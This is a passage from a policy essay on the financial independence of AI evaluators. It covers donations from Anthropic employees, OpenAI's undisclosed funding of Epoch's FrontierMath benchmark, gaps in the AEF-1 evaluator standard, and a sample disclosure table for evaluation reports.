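Spreading the money over many employees only partly solves the problem. If 200 Anthropic employees each gave an evaluator $50,000, no single donor could threaten the evaluator's $10 million budget. But a report that hurt Anthropic could annoy many of them at once, which would not happen with 200 unconnected donors.

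METR's ban avoids that risk, but it seems to leave a gap because it covers only gifts that employees make or direct themselves. METR also takes money from a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy, whose staff decide where the money goes. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund without directing anything to METR, and Transformer expects Longview to be among the groups that Anthropic's employees support. Employees would have much less influence through a pooled fund than through a direct gift, since they couldn't withdraw support from METR alone.

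### Share sales and the cost of refusing

These gifts could soon be far larger. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026). Transformer valued the pledges at $37.8 billion. It also reported that Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February.

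Three months later, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. QOSHE's *Fortunes Of Anthropic’s Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*, a repost of a *Forbes* article, implies that the pledges had grown to about $93 billion. A thousandth of that would be more than METR's donors promised in six months. Smith cites an estimate that public share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets.

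Much of this wealth is only on paper, and some donors may never give. Many of those who do will probably support global health or other causes unrelated to AI. But Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. An evaluator funded entirely by gifts from Anthropic's employees might satisfy that rule, because it would own no shares and receive nothing from the company itself.

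As AI company employees grow wealthier, organizations that refuse their donations will give up more money. Groups that accept the donations could train more of the field's future evaluators, and those that refuse may lose influence even if no one shows that their competitors were biased.

A ban on donors with any stake would also become impractical if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public, because foundations and ordinary savers would soon own some through investment funds. An evaluator could instead refuse donors who hold more than a set percentage of their wealth in AI companies. It would need a similar limit for its own investments. Epoch, for example, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

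## FrontierMath and the rules for disclosing funding

Readers can judge an evaluator's funding only if they know who the funders are, what they own, and what they got for their money. Epoch AI now publishes a list of its grants, but in 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models, without saying that OpenAI had paid for it.

### A mathematics test paid for by OpenAI

More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath, a test made up of new, unpublished problems. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2 per cent of it. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a November 2024 news article explaining that the questions remained unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

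Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several possible funders before agreeing to terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the solutions to all but 50, a set that Epoch was still finalizing when it published this account. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

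Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model the following month. On 20 December it added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". OpenAI was meanwhile advertising that o3 had scored 25.2 per cent on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2.0 per cent.

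Epoch still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. It did so only after one of its contractors drew attention to the arrangement in a LessWrong post in January 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the post, the mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 launch. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

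Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership sooner. But Epoch later acknowledged that many contributors had not known an AI company was paying, and that the contract had allowed Epoch to tell them.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information without waiting for complaints. It did not promise to stop taking industry funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems from it. Epoch's account does not include the amount OpenAI paid.

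### Why the delay did more damage than the money

OpenAI's payment was unlikely to bias the marking, because a mathematics problem with a definite answer leaves the marker little room to favour anyone. OpenAI's access to the solutions was more worrying, because a company that has the answers can train a model on them or use them to choose the best of several versions.

Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. OpenAI could also have kept the agreement and still used the problems to compare versions of its models.

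The 50 problems with hidden solutions were meant to settle such doubts, but they were not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. They were also too few to detect a small advantage. If a model solved 25 per cent of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, its score on the other 50 could easily differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance. The comparison would reveal a model that had memorized most of the answers, but probably not one that had gained five points from OpenAI's access.

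If Epoch had announced all this in November, readers could have treated o3's score as provisional. Some might have thought the arrangement ordinary, since a company that wants a hard test has to pay someone to write it. Instead, they learned about the funding on the day OpenAI was using the test to promote its model, and about the access a month later. The two late disclosures gave them good reason to wonder if Epoch had more to disclose.

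Had they known about OpenAI's involvement, contributors who did not want to help the company could have refused the work, and others might have asked for more money. Epoch's contract allowed it to give them that choice, and an apology afterward could not restore it.

### Rules in medicine and at think tanks

Medical journals ask authors to disclose their current and recent ties to companies. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the previous 36 months, compared with 48 at PNAS. A look-back period is useful because someone who no longer draws a salary from a company may still own its shares or hope to return.

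Journals mostly rely on authors to report their financial ties, and some of the blood pressure meta-analyses did not disclose all their authors' ties. Disclosure also depends on the rules, since patient groups declared their funding far more often to the US agency with stricter rules.

In the United States, a 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a searchable database called Open Payments. Anyone can compare the database with what a doctor declared in a paper, so omissions are much easier to catch. But the database does not cover company donations to patient groups.

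Some medical bodies also restrict what people with conflicts of interest can do. Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for panels that write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Restricting votes is a sensible addition to disclosure, which made advisers more biased in some experiments.

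A project called Transparify awarded think tanks up to five stars according to how fully they disclosed their donors and the amounts given. Anyone can produce such ratings from public websites, but they measure openness rather than independence. A think tank funded entirely by one oil company could earn top marks by disclosing that clearly.

A list of donors can also omit the most important information. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, said in an older statement that it accepted no donations from for-profit organizations and received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. It also disclosed that the chair of its advisory board worked at DeepMind, and explained when people with conflicts of interest had to withdraw from decisions. The statement disclosed more than many organizations do, but it gave no amounts and did not mention that Open Philanthropy's main donors had invested in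 Anthropic.

### What AEF-1 requires

AI evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Kalkar and colleagues list people from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, among those who wrote the standard. All three organizations were also early adopters.

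AEF-1 covers an evaluation's funding, access, methods, reporting and redactions. It does not require evaluators to refuse company money. SecureBio, which helped develop it, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others. It discloses in every public report whether it received funding, but does not promise to disclose the amount. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and no developer may control its research or finances.

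SecureBio lets developers see its reports before publication and identify confidential business information for redaction, but doesn't let them hide poor performance. If it redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects the conclusions. It also states which versions of a model it could test and for how long. Readers of such a report would know much more than the first readers of FrontierMath did.

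SecureBio has also adopted rules that go beyond the standard and would have prevented much of the FrontierMath trouble. It keeps some test questions entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. For other private tests, it doesn't give companies the solutions, and it reports only overall scores to them so that they can't adjust a model to particular questions.

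### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Bak-Coleman mapped the Forum members' ties to the industry, people involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. On 3 December Bak-Coleman published a second article arguing that the standard is full of loopholes.

Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, so it seems to have made little use of medicine's long experience. That is a fairer criticism than its length. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the medical editors' conflict policy takes about one, but AEF-1 covers much more than conflicts of interest.

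The most convincing objection is that the checklist covers current jobs but not recent or prospective ones. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" on the checklist. METR did disclose the talks to its readers, and Bak-Coleman relies on that disclosure. But an evaluator could have completed the checklist without mentioning the talks, and a stricter rule would have made the person step aside.

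Bak-Coleman gives two other examples. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked at OpenAI, but the report's checklist does not mention this. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the company's own published assessment of the model. None of these ties shows that a finding was wrong, but a journal with a look-back period would have asked about the previous work.

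AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would plausibly cover a job offer. But the patient groups' disclosures suggest that people are more likely to report a tie when asked about it directly.

Another loophole is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor to do so. An evaluator controlled by OpenAI could therefore assess Anthropic, as long as it disclosed any shares OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman gives the real example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI after taking an investment from Anthropic. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter is stricter than the standard on this point, because it says no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator.

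An invented case illustrates Bak-Coleman's objections about relatives and donors. A man leaves the AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister, and starts an evaluator with money from his father's charity. The father has invested in the company. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the sister's shares or the father's investment. A rule on relatives needs a limit, but siblings and parents are close enough to include.

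Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if their report is harsh. No disclosure rule could, but evaluators could at least state when their access ends and who decides whether to renew it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends written access terms that last several years. It checked Kenya's part in a joint exercise on AI agents against this standard and found nothing in the public record about how long access lasted or whether it could be renewed.

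The Forum does not appear to have replied publicly by 5 December, two days after the second article. In its September letter, it had conceded that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluation effective. Adding a look-back period and questions about job offers, relatives' shares and donors' investments would take about a page.

### A model disclosure

Evaluators could attach a short disclosure to each report. *Audit Cards* (2025) set a precedent by proposing a checklist, based on 28 earlier works, for reporting the circumstances of an AI evaluation. Companies could add the information to documents they already publish.

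The table below shows a disclosure by a hypothetical evaluator that is publishing an assessment of Company A. The evaluator has a $10 million budget and takes no company fees.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Fees from AI companies | None |
| In-kind support | 100 billion tokens, worth $1.5 million at list price: $900,000 from Company A, $400,000 from Company B and $200,000 from Company C |
| Donors of more than 2.5% of the budget | Foundation F, $4 million; Foundation G, $3 million; a government agency, $2 million |
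| Other donors | 310 people, $1 million in total, including $150,000 from employees of AI companies |
| Large donors' holdings | Foundation F has 30% of its assets in Company A's shares; Foundation G has less than 1% in AI companies |
| Staff ties in the past 36 months | Two of the 12 people on the assessment used to work for Company A; a third left the project after discussing a job there |
| Access | Six weeks with Company A's newest internal model; Company A can end access at any time and has not promised to renew it |
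| Publication rights | Company A saw a draft ten days before publication; it could redact confidential information but not veto the report |
| Redactions | Nine passages, two of which supported the main conclusion |

Describing this evaluator as having "no industry funding" would be true but would tell readers almost nothing. Company A and a foundation heavily invested in it supplied $4.9 million of the $11.5 million the evaluator received in money and tokens, or 43 per cent. The evaluator would still probably count as financially independent under Anthropic's criteria, since it owns no shares in the company it is testing and could survive without that company's tokens.

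The figures also show which threats would hurt the evaluator most. If Company A stopped providing free tokens, replacing them would cost $900,000, or 9 per cent of the budget. If Foundation F withdrew, the evaluator would lose 40 per cent of its cash and probably have to dismiss staff. If Company A ended access, the evaluator could still pay its staff but would have no internal model to test.

List price gives readers a common measure of in-kind support, but it can exaggerate the value. The tokens in the example have an average list price of $15 per million, or $1.5 million in total, but a large customer that negotiated a one-third discount would have paid $1 million. The evaluator might also have used far fewer tokens if it had been paying, so it should disclose the number of tokens as well as their price. Unreleased models have no list price, so the evaluator could use the price of the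 company's most similar public model and say so.

The threshold for naming donors should be a share of the budget rather than a fixed sum. With a threshold of $250,000, a group that spent $300,000 a year could get 80 per cent of its money from one donor without naming that donor. Gifts from AI company employees should also be disclosed as a separate total, because each gift may fall below the threshold.

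A donor's stake in an AI company is more informative as a share of the donor's assets than as a dollar amount, as the Ford Foundation's small stake in Anthropic illustrates. Evaluators can't inspect their donors' investments, so they would have to ask donors about them and report any refusal to answer.

The 36-month period for staff matches the medical editors' form. It suits salaries and consulting fees, but evaluators should disclose shares and job discussions regardless of when they began. They should also ask staff about shares held by their partners, parents, siblings and children. To protect staff, the published version can give the number of people with ties instead of their names.

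The disclosure should also cover who controls the evaluator's equipment and notes. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed devices and logs of evaluators' activity among the measures that could protect a company's secrets, but they warn that too much control over notes or access could make an assessment less independent or less credible. A company that can read evaluators' notes as they write them will know about an unfavorable finding long before it receives a draft.

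METR's recent reports contain good examples for the last three rows of the table. METR opens its November assessment with a summary of Anthropic's redactions. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues state how little access they had, which is useful because Anthropic had announced five days earlier that it was giving a METR team much more.

### Who should check, and what it would cost

An evaluator's disclosure can be true and still mislead, as Epoch's one-sentence acknowledgement of OpenAI did. The simplest check would be a public register like the American one for payments to doctors. AI companies would publish every payment and gift of tokens to an evaluator, and readers could compare that list with the evaluator's own. If a company reported giving $900,000 in tokens and the evaluator reported receiving $500,000, one of them would have to explain the difference.

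An accountant could confirm the evaluator's income and its large donors. Redactions are harder to check, because the checker has to see the original text and judge whether the missing passages are important. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality would be better suited to this than another evaluator, which might compete with the first for access.

The EU's AI Office could become such a checker. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission, the experts suggested clarifying parts of it, including the criteria for financial and management independence. But the Commission defines independence only in relation to the company that provides the model, so a system built on that definition might miss Foundation F.

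The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. It could require full disclosure as a condition of payment, which would be a powerful incentive. But it would be judging the independence of organizations that depend on its money, so someone else should check a sample of its decisions. The Forum could improve the questions, but it should not check the answers, because its members would be checking one another.

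Disclosure would take up a larger share of small groups' budgets. If collecting the information and having an accountant confirm it cost $15,000 a year, the hypothetical evaluator would spend 0.15 per cent of its budget, while a group that spent $300,000 a year would spend 5 per cent. Small groups could publish the parts about donors and staff once a year and add only the access, publication and redaction terms to each report. A public body or a large foundation could pay for the accountant.

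Some donors would stop giving if they had to be named. An employee of an AI company who supports a critical evaluator may reasonably fear for their job, and a wealthy donor may not want hundreds of requests for money. Small donors should be able to remain anonymous to the public. A donor who supplies 40 per cent of the budget has too much influence to stay anonymous, even if the evaluator loses the grant by naming them. For donors near the disclosure threshold, the evaluator could give the name to a confidential checker and publish only the amount and whether the donor has a large stake in an AI company.
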